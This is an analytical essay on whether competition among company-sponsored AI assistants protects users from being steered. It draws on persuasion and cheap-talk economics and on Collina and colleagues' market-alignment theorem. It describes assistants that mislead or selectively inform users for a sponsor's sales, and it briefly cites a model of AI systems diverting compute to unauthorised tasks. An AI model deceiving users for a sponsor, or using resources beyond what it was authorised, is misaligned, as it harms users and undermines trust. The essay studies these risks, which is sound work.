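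Together, the two inequalities give R ≤ n − (M − P)/2. The difference M − P equals n − R₀, the number of answers she would expect to get wrong by herself. Substituting that gives the bound.

If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, because the assistant can apply the buy-or-not rule to each fact separately, which gives the sponsor the full M and leaves her with R₀. Correlation helps her because a slanted answer to one question can reveal the truth about another. In Yachbes and Tardos's example with six correlated facts, she would get 3.1 right by herself and can get 3.9 right with the assistant, an improvement of about 26%. The sponsor gets 5 "yes" guesses instead of the 5.8 it could get if the facts were independent. The largest possible improvement is therefore between 26% and 50%, and Yachbes and Tardos leave the exact figure open.

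This sponsor does not care whether she is right. An insurer that loses money when a member skips a treatment she needs has some reason to tell her the truth, so its assistant might exceed the bound. The bound also assumes that when several rules are equally good for the sponsor, the assistant follows the one that is best for her, and she could easily do worse.

### When she cannot know the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption that an adviser can commit in advance with examples such as an agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals, or researchers who must register a drug trial before they enrol anyone. An employee using her insurer's assistant has no assurance that it is bound by such a commitment. Economists call communication cheap talk when the adviser has made no commitment and can say anything without penalty.

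With cheap talk in the buy-or-not example, the vendor would recommend the treatment to everyone, so the user would ignore the recommendation and decline. She is right 70% of the time, the same as under the vendor's best rule, but purchases fall from 60% to 0. Only the vendor loses by being unable to commit, so it would have good reason to publish its rule and let outsiders verify it. A published rule therefore doesn't prove that an assistant serves the user.

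Cheap talk can inform the user when the adviser's interests partly match hers. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that the adviser then reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected some incorrect statements in the proof, but the theorem stands. Crawford and Sobel's standard example can be recast as a clinic advising on physiotherapy. The user needs between 0 and 10 sessions, with every amount equally likely, and the clinic would like her to take one more than she needs. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the number she takes and the number it prefers.

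The clinic's assistant cannot credibly give her an exact number, because she would expect it to exaggerate. It can credibly tell her whether she needs "few" sessions, meaning fewer than 3, or "many". She takes 1.5 sessions if it says "few" and 6.5 if it says "many", the averages of the two ranges. At the boundary, where she needs 3 sessions and the clinic wants 4, both responses are 2.5 sessions from what the clinic wants, so the assistant has no reason to misreport. If the clinic wanted only a tenth of a session more than she needed, its assistant could credibly use up to seven ranges. If the clinic wanted at least 2.5 more, its assistant could tell her nothing credible. There is also always an equilibrium in which she ignores the assistant, so useful advice is not guaranteed even when the conflict of interest is small.

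*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. The models in the flight test behaved much like such an adviser. If the user knows that the vendor's assistant has the facts and could prove them without effort or expense, the assistant cannot steer her by withholding them. It would prove that she needed the treatment whenever that was true, so she can correctly conclude from its silence that she doesn't.

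A ban on lying could therefore give her the full aligned benchmark, but the vendor can get round it by choosing in advance what its assistant finds out. If the assistant asks only a few crude questions about symptoms, which flag everyone who needs the treatment and 3/7 of those who don't, it can report every result honestly and 60% of users will still buy. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when the user knows how the sponsor gathers its information and the sponsor cannot lie about the results, the outcomes are the same as under commitment, even if the sponsor is free to withhold results.

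### Advisers who disagree

In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied several interested parties who all know the facts and can prove them. A decision-maker who reasons well may need only one of them, because she can draw conclusions from its silence. Competition matters more for a naive decision-maker, who believes whatever somebody proves but infers nothing from silence. She still decides correctly if, for every wrong decision she might make, at least one party would prefer the right one. In the buy-or-not example, adding an employer that pays for the treatment and wants nobody to have it would be enough. The vendor would prove that she needed the treatment if she did, and otherwise the employer would prove that she didn't.

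Evidence is often incomplete and costly to present, and in that case a second adviser can make the first less forthcoming. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study advisers who each may hold a separate piece of evidence. If disclosure is free, each adviser discloses what it would have disclosed alone. If disclosure is costly, an adviser with only mildly favourable evidence weighs the cost against the damage from silence, which leaves the user more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. When there is a second adviser, the first can expect the other's evidence to move the user part of the way back towards the truth, so it has less reason to disclose its own. This happens even if the second adviser wants the opposite decision, and the user can end up worse off with two advisers than with one.

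If concealment is costly instead, the effect reverses and each adviser makes the other disclose more. Fines are one such cost. In 2015, the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies two biased experts who both know the truth, can lie freely, and speak in turn. In the model, the decision-maker always gains from consulting both if the experts' biases are opposed, but never if they lean the same way. Even opposed experts do not reveal everything in one round, though they may in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

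Krishna and Morgan's experts disagree about a single quantity. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that with two or more quantities, full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict. Suppose the employee must decide how generous her cover should be and how wide a network of doctors she needs. Her employer wants her to have less generous cover but does not care about the network, while her insurer wants her to have a narrow network but does not care how generous the cover is. She can ask the employer's assistant about the network and the insurer's assistant about the cover, because neither has a reason to mislead her on that question.

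The method also works when each sponsor cares about both quantities. Each sponsor is always nearly indifferent to some combination of the two, and the user can rely on that sponsor's assistant for that combination. Battaglini's working paper shows that when losses grow with the square of the distance and the advisers report simultaneously, it is enough that the sponsors' ideal points and the user's do not all lie on one line. If they did, both assistants would be reliable about the same combination, and she would learn nothing trustworthy about the rest.

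This result is fragile, partly because it assumes an unlimited range of possible needs and choices, whereas an employee picks from a short list of plans. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) show that when the range is limited, full revelation can fail if the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions. The employee must also know what each sponsor wants so that she can decide which assistant to ask which question. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of Full Revelation in Multisender Cheap Talk*, allow her to be unsure of both the direction and the size of the biases. Full revelation is then still possible, but only for certain combinations of possible biases and limits on her choices.

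### Competition between disclosure rules

When several sponsors commit to disclosure rules, each has to consider what the others will reveal. Suppose the vendor's assistant uses its best rule from the buy-or-not example, so that 60 users receive a recommendation and 30 of them need the treatment. The employer, which wants nobody to buy, can have its assistant identify one of those 30. Just under half of the remaining 59 need the treatment (29 people), so all 59 decline and purchases fall from 60 to 1. The vendor can respond by identifying one of the 59 who does not need it. Exactly half of the other 58 need it, so they buy again. Each sponsor can keep revealing a little more to reverse the other's gain, until nothing is left to reveal. The only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure, which gives the user a score of 1.

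In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) look for a more general result. They compare competing sponsors with colluding sponsors, who choose their rules together to maximise their joint benefit. Competition never reveals strictly less than collusion, whatever the sponsors want, if and only if the sponsors' available rules meet one condition: whatever the others reveal, each sponsor can by itself raise the total information to any more informative level that the group could reach. If colluding sponsors would reveal more than competing ones do, at least one sponsor would gain from the extra information. Under the condition, that sponsor could supply it alone, so the competitors could not have been in equilibrium.

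The condition fails when each sponsor has its own private data. Suppose a plan suits the employee only if her doctor is in the network, which the insurer knows, and her share of the premium is low, which the employer knows. Each has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other, and she will switch to the plan only if she is at least 60% sure that it suits her. Both sponsors want her to switch. If only one of them reveals good news, her belief rises from 25% to 50%, so she doesn't switch. Neither sponsor gains by revealing anything alone, so there is an equilibrium in which both reveal nothing. Colluding sponsors would tell her both facts, or at least enough to persuade her.

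Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is modest. Competing sponsors may reveal more about some matters and less about others than colluding ones would, which can leave the user worse off, as Gentzkow and Kamenica noted in the 2011 version of their paper. Collusion is also a low standard, because if colluding sponsors would have told the user nothing, competing ones can satisfy the theorem by telling her nothing too. A guarantee measured against a loyal assistant requires an assumption about what the sponsors want, such as the market alignment condition that Collina and colleagues use.

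## When does competition between assistants protect the user?

Even if every assistant has a biased sponsor, the user can do almost as well as she would with a loyal one, provided the biases roughly cancel out. Collina and colleagues proved this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, posted in September 2025 and revised in February 2026. Their condition applies to the sponsors as a group, so it can hold even if no company intends to serve her loyally.

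### How biases cancel

In the example of the doctor whose medical model favours its sponsor's drugs, each drug has only one manufacturer. Collina and colleagues point out that if all the relevant manufacturers sponsor models, their biases offset one another.

Suppose three companies make one drug each, and each company values the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Each would accept a drug up to 0.3 worse for the patient to make a sale. But exactly one company earns the bonus whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the average of the three objectives is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. Adding 0.1 to every option doesn't change their order, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor does.

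Market alignment is the general version of this condition. Let u(a, y) be the user's benefit from action a when the facts are y, and let v_i(a, y) be what the same outcome is worth to sponsor i, with all objectives scaled to run from 0 to 1. The market is aligned with error ε if there are non-negative weights λ_i, adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|λ_1 v_1(a, y) + … + λ_k v_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

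for every action and every possible state of the facts. In the drug example, each weight is 1/3, c is −0.1 and ε is 0.

The weights can make up for unequal stakes. If one company's bonus were 0.6 and the others' stayed at 0.3, weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would balance them again. The weights and the sum appear only in the proof, so nobody has to know or calculate them. The weights cannot be negative, because a sponsor that wanted the exact opposite of what the user wants would never act on the reverse of its own objective.

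The error measures how far the market is from perfect balance. If the doctor can also prescribe a cheap generic that nobody sponsors, the average of the three objectives adds 0.1 to each branded drug and nothing to the generic. The best constant is then −0.05, which leaves an error of 0.05.

### Picking one assistant

Collina and colleagues study several versions of the game. The proof is shortest for the version in which the user picks one assistant and relies only on it.

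As before, the sponsors first commit simultaneously to their assistants' rules. The user compares the rules and picks the assistant that would give her the highest average benefit over all the questions she expects to have. The facts of her case arise only after she has chosen, and she and the assistant each see some of them. The two then talk, and she acts. Her action helps or hurts every sponsor, including those whose assistants she did not pick. A company that signs a contract with one AI provider after a trial period is in roughly this position.

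Let U* be the aligned benchmark and U the user's benefit in some equilibrium. If U is at least U*, she has lost nothing, so suppose U is lower.

Any sponsor could switch its assistant to the loyal rule, the one a sponsor with exactly the user's objective would choose. The user would then pick that assistant, because it would give her U*, which is more than any other assistant gives her. Since she talks to no other assistant, she would then act the same way whichever sponsor had made the switch.

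Now compare each sponsor's position before and after such a switch. Let V_i be what sponsor i gets on average in the equilibrium, and V_i* what it would get if she used a loyal assistant. In an equilibrium no sponsor gains by changing its own rule, so V_i* ≤ V_i for every sponsor. Multiplying each inequality by that sponsor's weight and adding them all up gives

λ_1 V_1* + … + λ_k V_k* ≤ λ_1 V_1 + … + λ_k V_k.

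Market alignment ties both sides to the user's benefit. It holds for every action and every state of the facts, so it also holds on average. The left side is therefore at least U* − c − ε, and the right side is at most U − c + ε. Combining the three inequalities,

U* − c − ε ≤ U − c + ε,

and so U ≥ U* − 2ε. The harm to her is at most 2ε in every equilibrium.

If she were losing more than 2ε, a loyal assistant would raise both her own benefit and the weighted total of the sponsors' objectives. At least one sponsor would then gain by offering her that assistant, so the market could not have been in equilibrium. For example, if the models on the market steered patients towards drug X when Y was better for them, the maker of Y would be an obvious sponsor to do this. In the example with the unsponsored generic, the doctor's loss is at most 0.1.

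The argument still holds under some changes to the model. If a sponsor also earns a fee when the user picks its assistant, it has even more reason to switch to the loyal rule, because switching would win it the fee. If she notices a difference between two assistants only when it exceeds 0.1, the sponsor's switch would still attract her if she were losing more than that, so her loss is at most the larger of 0.1 and 2ε. Collina and colleagues add that the sum of objectives has to track hers only for outcomes that could occur in an equilibrium or under the loyal rule, and can differ greatly from hers for other outcomes.

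Competition protects the user only if she can choose her assistant. If her employer chooses it and cares mainly about cost, a sponsor that switches to the rule most loyal to her may lose the contract.

Market alignment can also remove steering. If ε is zero and a loyal assistant could always identify a single best action for the user, she takes that action in every equilibrium. She would still take it if one sponsor's objective changed and the market stayed aligned, so that sponsor would not be steering her.

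### A vendor against an insurer

In the buy-or-not example, where 30 users in 100 need the treatment, a vendor that cared only about sales and had no rivals could leave the user's average score at 0.7, the same as with no advice. Now add an insurer that would rather she did not buy. Each sponsor gives half its weight to her score and half to its own commercial result:

| What happens | User's score | Vendor | Insurer | Vendor plus insurer |
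|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs it and buys | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Needs it and declines | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does not need it and buys | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does not need it and declines | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The sponsors' objectives always add up to her score plus 0.5. The market is therefore aligned with no error, and she scores 1.0 in every equilibrium. (The weights are 1 each, so they add up to 2 instead of 1. Collina and colleagues note that this makes no difference to the selection theorem.)

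Suppose the vendor's assistant still recommends the treatment to 3/7 of the people who do not need it, while the insurer's assistant tells the user nothing. If she uses the vendor's assistant, she scores 0.7 and buys 60% of the time, and the insurer gets 0.55. If the insurer's assistant told her the truth instead, she would use that assistant, score 1.0 and buy 30% of the time, and the insurer would get 0.85. The insurer therefore has a good reason to make its assistant honest, even though it wants her to buy as little as possible.

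With equal weights on commerce and the user's score, a vendor on its own gets 0.65 whether its assistant misleads her or tells her everything, because each unnecessary sale lowers the vendor's objective through her score as much as it raises it through commerce. If both sponsors gave 60% of their weight to commerce, a lone vendor would prefer to mislead her, since it would get 0.64 instead of 0.58. With the insurer in the market, the two objectives would add up to 0.8 times her score plus 0.6, and she would again score 1.0.

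The same is true if both sponsors give 99% of their weight to commerce, but their commercial interests then have to cancel almost exactly. Their objectives add up to only 0.02 times her score plus a constant. Rescaling that sum to match her score means multiplying it by 50, which also multiplies any imbalance between the sponsors by 50. This factor grows as the sponsors give her score less weight, so the cancellation has to be more exact.

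### Opposed sponsors who do not care about her

If the vendor and the insurer care only about sales, their objectives add up to a constant that does not depend on her score, so the smallest possible ε is 0.5. The theorem then guarantees only that she scores at least 0, which she already knew.

She still learns the truth. Suppose she picks one assistant and scores less than 1. If she buys more than 30% of the time, the insurer would gain by offering her an honest assistant, because she would switch and buy less often. If she buys less than 30% of the time, the vendor would gain by offering an honest one, because she would switch and buy more often. If she buys exactly 30% of the time, her unnecessary purchases and missed treatments are equally common, and the insurer could get her to switch by preventing some of the unnecessary purchases, even without reducing the missed treatments. She therefore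 makes no mistakes in any equilibrium, so market alignment is sufficient to protect her but not necessary.

Opposed sponsors also inform her fully if she listens to both, as in the earlier contest between the vendor and an employer. There, each sponsor could respond to exactly which users the other had identified. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that the result holds without such fine control. In its model, the sponsors gather evidence independently, as two lobbyists do when each commissions its own report, and one side's gain is always the other's loss.

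When two sponsors have opposed interests and only two states are possible, such as needing the treatment or not, the user learns the truth in every equilibrium unless the sponsors are indifferent to everything she might learn. Either sponsor could reveal everything by itself, so neither will accept less than it would get under full disclosure. Neither can get more, because one sponsor's gain is the other's loss. Ravindran and Cui show that if any doubt remained, at least one sponsor could do better than under full disclosure by providing evidence that nearly settled the question. With more than two states and a limited list of options, the user almost always learns enough to choose correctly. If the sponsors' interests are nearly but not exactly opposed, they still reveal nearly everything.

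A version of the result holds even if each sponsor has only one kind of test and can choose only how often to repeat it, as a company might choose the number of patients in a trial. But if the sponsors have very few kinds of evidence to choose from, adding an opponent can leave the user with less information.

A user may get the truth even from sponsors that nearly always want the same thing. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that carries over to two vendors of a treatment that half of all users need. Each vendor usually wants her to buy the treatment, but in 1 case in 100, independently of the other, it wants whatever is best for her, perhaps because an unnecessary sale would end in a refund. If she picks one vendor's assistant and listens only to it, she learns the truth in every equilibrium and scores 1.0.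 If she listens to both, she scores about 0.51 in at least one equilibrium.

When a user picks only one assistant, a rival can copy that assistant's rule and correct some of its mistakes in the rare cases where the rival's interests match hers. She would then switch to the rival, and both would benefit. When she listens to both assistants, a vendor gains nothing by being slightly more honest than the other, because she hears the other's advice anyway.

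Gradwohl and colleagues conclude that a user with a free choice may do better to limit herself to one adviser. That advice depends on her ability to detect very small differences between rules. If the 1% fell to zero, both vendors could go back to misleading her, and she would score 0.5. The market-alignment theorem depends less on this ability because it relies on her switching to a loyal assistant, which is a large improvement whenever she is losing a lot.

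### What people do in the laboratory

All these results assume that sponsors work out their best strategies. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, tested that assumption on American students, using almost the same numbers as the buy-or-not example. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue, and one student, the receiver, guessed its colour. Another student, the sender, earned money whenever the guess was red. The sender chose a device that revealed the colour, a device that reported every red ball and 20% of blue balls as red, or no device at all. The receiver saw both the device and its report.

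With one sender, receivers guessed correctly 86% of the time. Wu and Ye then added a second sender, who earned money when the guess was blue and moved after seeing the first sender's device and report. In theory, the first sender should now always reveal the colour, because the second would rebut a biased report. Correct guesses rose to 93%, halfway to the 100% expected with full information.

First senders used the biased device in about 48% of rounds, down from 66%, but it remained their most common choice. Almost three quarters of the extra information came from the second sender's own reports. First senders had little reason to be more honest, because second senders did not always rebut them effectively and receivers did not always draw the right conclusion from a rebuttal. In practice, the biased and honest devices earned first senders the same amount. Companies with large research budgets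 might come closer to the theory than students did over 30 rounds, but their users would still be ordinary people.

### Consulting all the assistants

A user who consults every assistant has more information, but it is harder to prove that she will do well. When one sponsor switches to the loyal rule, she still hears from the others, and what she does may depend on which sponsor switched. The inequalities in the proof would then refer to different outcomes, so we could learn nothing about her benefit by adding them up.

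Collina and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one loyal assistant could tell her enough to identify her best action. She would then take that action whoever told her, and the same bound of 2ε follows. The assumption holds whenever an assistant can pass on everything it knows in a form she can use. Such an equilibrium always exists, because if two assistants tell her everything, neither sponsor can keep anything from her by changing its rule.

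Competition protects the user only if the sponsors respond to one another. Suppose the vendor and the insurer that each give 60% of their weight to commerce design their assistants as if they had no rival. The vendor's assistant recommends the treatment to 3/7 of the users who do not need it. The insurer's assistant tells the user nothing, because without advice she would decline anyway. She consults both and scores 0.7, even though the market is perfectly aligned.

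Collina and colleagues give a similar example with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who ignore each other. The judge hears both and scores 5/3 out of a possible 2, the same as if she had convicted everyone without hearing evidence. Collecting opinions from differently biased assistants therefore does not protect the user by itself. The protection comes from each sponsor's fear that a rival will offer the user something better.

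The analysis so far assumes that every assistant knows the same facts. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lets each assistant have its own information and extends the analysis to many users. It compares each user's benefit with what she would get from a loyal assistant that knows only the information all the real assistants share. If only the insurer's assistant knows which doctors are about to leave the network, the guarantee does not ensure that the user benefits from that information.

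### Choosing imperfectly

People often pick an option that is not quite the best. Collina and colleagues represent this with a standard model called quantal response, in which the probability that a user chooses an option is proportional to e^(sx), where x is her estimate of its benefit and s measures how sharply she distinguishes between options. At s = 10, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as one whose estimated benefit is 0.1 lower. The researchers also assume that she consults all the assistants and honestly tells each one, at every stage of the conversation, how good she thinks each option is.

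Her total loss is then at most 2ε + ln(n)/s, where n is the number of options, plus a term for the inaccuracy of her estimates. With 10 options and s = 50, imperfect choice alone adds at most about 0.046 to her loss.

A little imprecision in her choices can even help the proof. If she always took the option that looked best, a tiny change in her estimates could reverse her decision, and it might matter a lot which assistant had informed her. Under quantal response, a small change in her estimates changes her behaviour only slightly. A loyal assistant therefore only needs to give her approximately correct estimates of each option, whereas the earlier result required it to identify the best one exactly. Collina and colleagues suggest that a calculating user might commit to choosing this way.

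The guarantee has two weaknesses. It requires her information and the assistants' to overlap, as two noisy measurements of the same thing do, and may not apply if she knows one half of a puzzle and they know the other. The term for inaccurate estimates also shrinks extremely slowly. For a decision between buying and declining, even in a perfectly aligned market, the formula guarantees her more than the 0.7 she would score without advice only after more than 10²² rounds of conversation, though one honest message would give her 1.0. The theorem shows that imperfect choice need not destroy the protection, but its numbers are useless for predicting her score.

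### Tests of market alignment

Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of many imperfect objectives can come closer to a user's objective than the best single one. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection in the role of an everyday person who relies on gut feeling, and used its ratings as the user's objective. They then had GPT-4.1 reword the prompt 100 times and used the ratings from each version as the objective of a slightly misaligned assistant.

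A second test used films from the MovieLens database. The user's objective was the average rating human viewers gave each film, and the assistants were 100 rewordings of a prompt about a typical viewer. In both tests, the researchers fitted the weights on one part of the data and measured the error on another.

| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in error, any non-negative weights | about 52% | about 75% |
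| Fall in error, weights adding up to 1 | about 52% | about 71% |
| Assistants used, any non-negative weights | about 18 of 100 | about 26 of 100 |

The falls are relative to the best single assistant. Replacing the rewordings with prompts based on distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, gave similar results.

These figures measure the average squared error, so the typical error fell by less, roughly 31% for the moral scenarios and 46% to 50% for the films. The theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states, so a combination that fitted 999 scenarios perfectly and missed one badly would do very well in this test but could still have a large ε.

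A third test used OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with answers from individual respondents and nine language models. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people from each survey panel and tried to reproduce each person's answers with a weighted combination of the models' answers. On the four panels they present, the best combination with non-negative weights consistently came closer than the best single model, and the fit generally improved as they added models.

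None of these stand-ins for assistants had anything to sell. The rewordings were meant to describe the same person, and a model's answer to a survey question is not what its maker wants users to do. No rewording captures how an insurer's interest in cheaper treatment differs from a member's interest in good care. To test market alignment for the employee choosing a health plan, a researcher would need to know how much the employer, insurer and broker each gain from every plan on the employee's list, and those figures are mostly confidential.

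### Simulated competition

Collina and colleagues also simulated the selection game, with up to five or six sponsors whose objectives were set out in tables. The user had no information of her own and received a single message. Each sponsor started with the rule it would use if it had no rivals. The sponsors then took turns changing their rules whenever a change would win the user over and benefit the sponsor, until none of them wanted to change.

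The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts. In some cases with a positive ε she did exactly that well, so nobody can improve the bound of 2ε in general. In most cases she did better. Going from one sponsor to two usually brought a significant gain, which is encouraging for markets with few competitors. In an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Collina and colleagues add that competition helped her reliably only when the market was aligned.

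A small misalignment can survive competition. In one of the tables, the sponsors are six groups of film fans, and the user has the average viewer's tastes. She rates *Star Wars* above *The Matrix*, at 0.85 against 0.84, but none of the six groups does. If an assistant recommended *The Matrix*, no sponsor would gain by correcting it, so she may lose 0.01 however many of these groups compete for her.

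The simulations check the theorem's arithmetic in small markets and suggest that sponsors could reach an equilibrium by simple trial and error. But the simulated sponsors knew the user's objective exactly and could calculate how she would respond to every rule. The simulations also didn't use language models to write or follow the rules, or require human users to tell a good assistant from a bad one.

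### How many assistants would it take?

Market alignment might also arise by accident. Suppose every company tries and fails to build a loyal assistant, but for any given action and state, each assistant's objective equals the user's on average and its error is independent of the others'. The errors will then tend to cancel in a simple average of enough assistants' objectives.

Collina and colleagues calculate how many are enough. For one action in one state, the chance that the average of k assistants is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2kε²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplying by the number of combinations of actions and states limits the chance of such an error anywhere. To keep that chance below δ, the number of assistants must satisfy

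k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²).

With 10 actions, 10 states, ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the numerator is ln 200 − ln 0.05, or about 8.29. Dividing by 0.02 gives 414.7, so the formula requires 415 assistants to guarantee that the user ends up within 0.2 of the aligned benchmark.

The number of assistants needed depends far more on the precision required than on the complexity of the decision. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 states, 876 assistants would be enough. If ε were halved to 0.05 in the original case, 1,659 would be enough. These figures are upper limits. With well-chosen weights, far fewer assistants can provide a good fit, as they did in the tests.

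The assumption that errors average out to zero is harder to defend. If it held, a simple average of many assistants would come close to the user's objective. In the film test, the simple average of all 100 did worse than the best single assistant, which suggests the rewordings shared a bias that adding more would not remove.

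## When does competition fail to protect the user?

### Sponsors that want the same thing

Competition fails to protect the user when every sponsor gains from the same mistake, because no sponsor then gains by correcting it. Suppose the sponsors in the buy-or-not example are a manufacturer, a clinic and a pharmacy, and each gains whenever the user buys the treatment, no matter whose assistant advised her. If all three assistants use the single seller's best rule and recommend the treatment to the same people, 60 users in 100 buy. No advice can get more users to buy if they reason well, so no sponsor can gain by changing its own rule, and the three rules form an equilibrium. The user scores 0.7, the same as with no advice, and would still score 0.7 with a hundred such assistants.

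Any weighted sum of these objectives rewards only sales, so ε is again at least 0.5 and the market-alignment theorem gives her no guarantee. Gentzkow and Kamenica's comparison with colluding sponsors gives her none either, because these sponsors would choose the same rule if they colluded. Adding one insurer that lost money on every sale would help her more than adding any number of sellers, because that insurer would gain by offering her an honest assistant.

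Full disclosure is also an equilibrium for the same three sponsors, but they then sell to 30 users instead of 60. A sponsor that turns biased loses nothing while another stays honest, and if they all turn biased, they all gain. In the biased equilibrium, a sponsor that turned honest would halve everybody's sales, including its own. The biased equilibrium therefore seems more likely to last. Because a market can settle in a bad equilibrium even when a good one exists, it matters that Collina and colleagues prove their guarantee for every equilibrium of an aligned market.

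Sponsors often have reason to avoid full disclosure. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that under fairly mild conditions there is an equilibrium in which the user learns her best action, but that it need not be the only one. They also searched 1,250 randomly generated games for local equilibria, in which no sponsor gains by changing its rule slightly. Those they found were typically better for every sponsor than full disclosure, often by a large margin. Full disclosure is the best possible outcome for the user, so these equilibria can make her worse off but never better off.

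*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds a related problem in a model of a whole economy. Companies hand computing power to AI systems, which may divert some of it to tasks nobody authorised. Diversion makes useful computing power more valuable, so market prices reward honest work. But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, and this risk reduces the return to honest work more than the reward for diversion. The economy can therefore settle at a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion, though such guesses are weak evidence.

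### Assistants that make the same mistakes

Assistants may make similar mistakes even when their sponsors have different interests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Correlation on this scale undermines the hope that many imperfect assistants will average out to a loyal one. If the errors of k assistants are equally large and every pair has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of one assistant's error, is

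√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the assistants' errors were independent, averaging the 415 assistants from the earlier calculation would reduce the typical error by 95%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.77, averaging all 415 would reduce the typical error by only 12%, and averaging just three would reduce it by 8%.

Market alignment concerns what sponsors want, so it does not cover forecasting errors, which are mistakes about facts. A mistake that every available model shares does not count as harm relative to the aligned benchmark, because a loyal assistant with the same false belief would also mislead the user. However, shared mistakes make agreement between assistants weak evidence that any of them is right.

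Choosing assistants from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. In one set of test results, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between the two. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that the four GPT and Claude models it compared all got the same six of 46 difficult questions wrong, though that sample is too small to prove much.

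Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety has a limited effect. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two assistants each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, 3.3% if the errors had a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% at 0.36. In tests of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal activity. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, gives about as much information as two independent votes.

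A user who overlooks this will trust agreement too much. In the buy-or-not example, one recommendation from an assistant with the seller's rule correctly raises her belief that she needs the treatment from 30% to 50%. If three such assistants always agree and she mistakes them for independent advisers, their recommendations will raise her belief to 84%, although the chance is still 50%. She would then buy even if she required a 75% chance of needing the treatment.

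Competing models can also respond to a sponsor in the same way. In Wu and colleagues' payday-loan test, three models from different makers usually suggested a lender, so a user who switched between them would often have received the same bad advice. But the researchers gave every model the same instruction, so the test does not show that the companies want the same thing.

### Comparing assistants

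Rival sellers can be less dangerous when each profits only from sales through its own assistant. If they all use the biased rule, one seller can offer a slightly more honest assistant, attract all the others' users and still sell to nearly 60% of them. The others must then become even more honest, and this continues until they all tell the truth. Shops undercut one another's prices in a similar way, but users can't check an assistant's honesty as easily as shoppers can check a price.

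Suppose instead that users notice only a large improvement, so that nothing short of complete honesty makes them switch. Let k sellers share the users equally, and let q be the share of users who would move to an honest assistant if one appeared. The seller that offers it gains users but sells to only 30% of them instead of 60%. It comes out ahead only if

q > 1/(k − 1).

With ten sellers, honesty pays if more than a ninth of users would switch. With three, more than half would have to switch. With two, honesty never pays, even if every user would switch.

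Collina and colleagues suggest that the user observes an assistant's rule indirectly, by knowing which product she is using and how it has answered her and others before. The biased assistant gives wrong advice in 30 cases out of 100. If she always found out afterwards whether the advice had been right, she would have a 96% chance of catching at least one mistake within nine uses. She would need about 300 uses for a 95% chance of catching an assistant that was wrong only once in 100 cases. But an employee chooses her health plan once a year, and a patient who recovers after a treatment may never learn that she would have recovered without it.

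She must also draw the right conclusions from what she hears. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume she uses the assistants optimally and revises her beliefs correctly. Even the students in Wu and Ye's experiment, who could see how each sender's device worked, did not always draw the right conclusions. Users of real assistants often miss even labelled advertising. A user who takes every recommendation at face value can score as little as 0.3, compared with 0.7 without advice. If she does not suspect a sponsor, she has no particular reason to look for another assistant.

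### When somebody else picks the assistant

Collina and colleagues call the user Alice, and write that "Alice or her employer" might sign a contract with one provider after a trial period. Their theorem treats the two as wanting the same thing. If they don't, competition serves whoever chooses the provider. The proof still works if the employer's objective replaces the user's, but it then shows that the employer does almost as well as it would with an assistant loyal to the employer.

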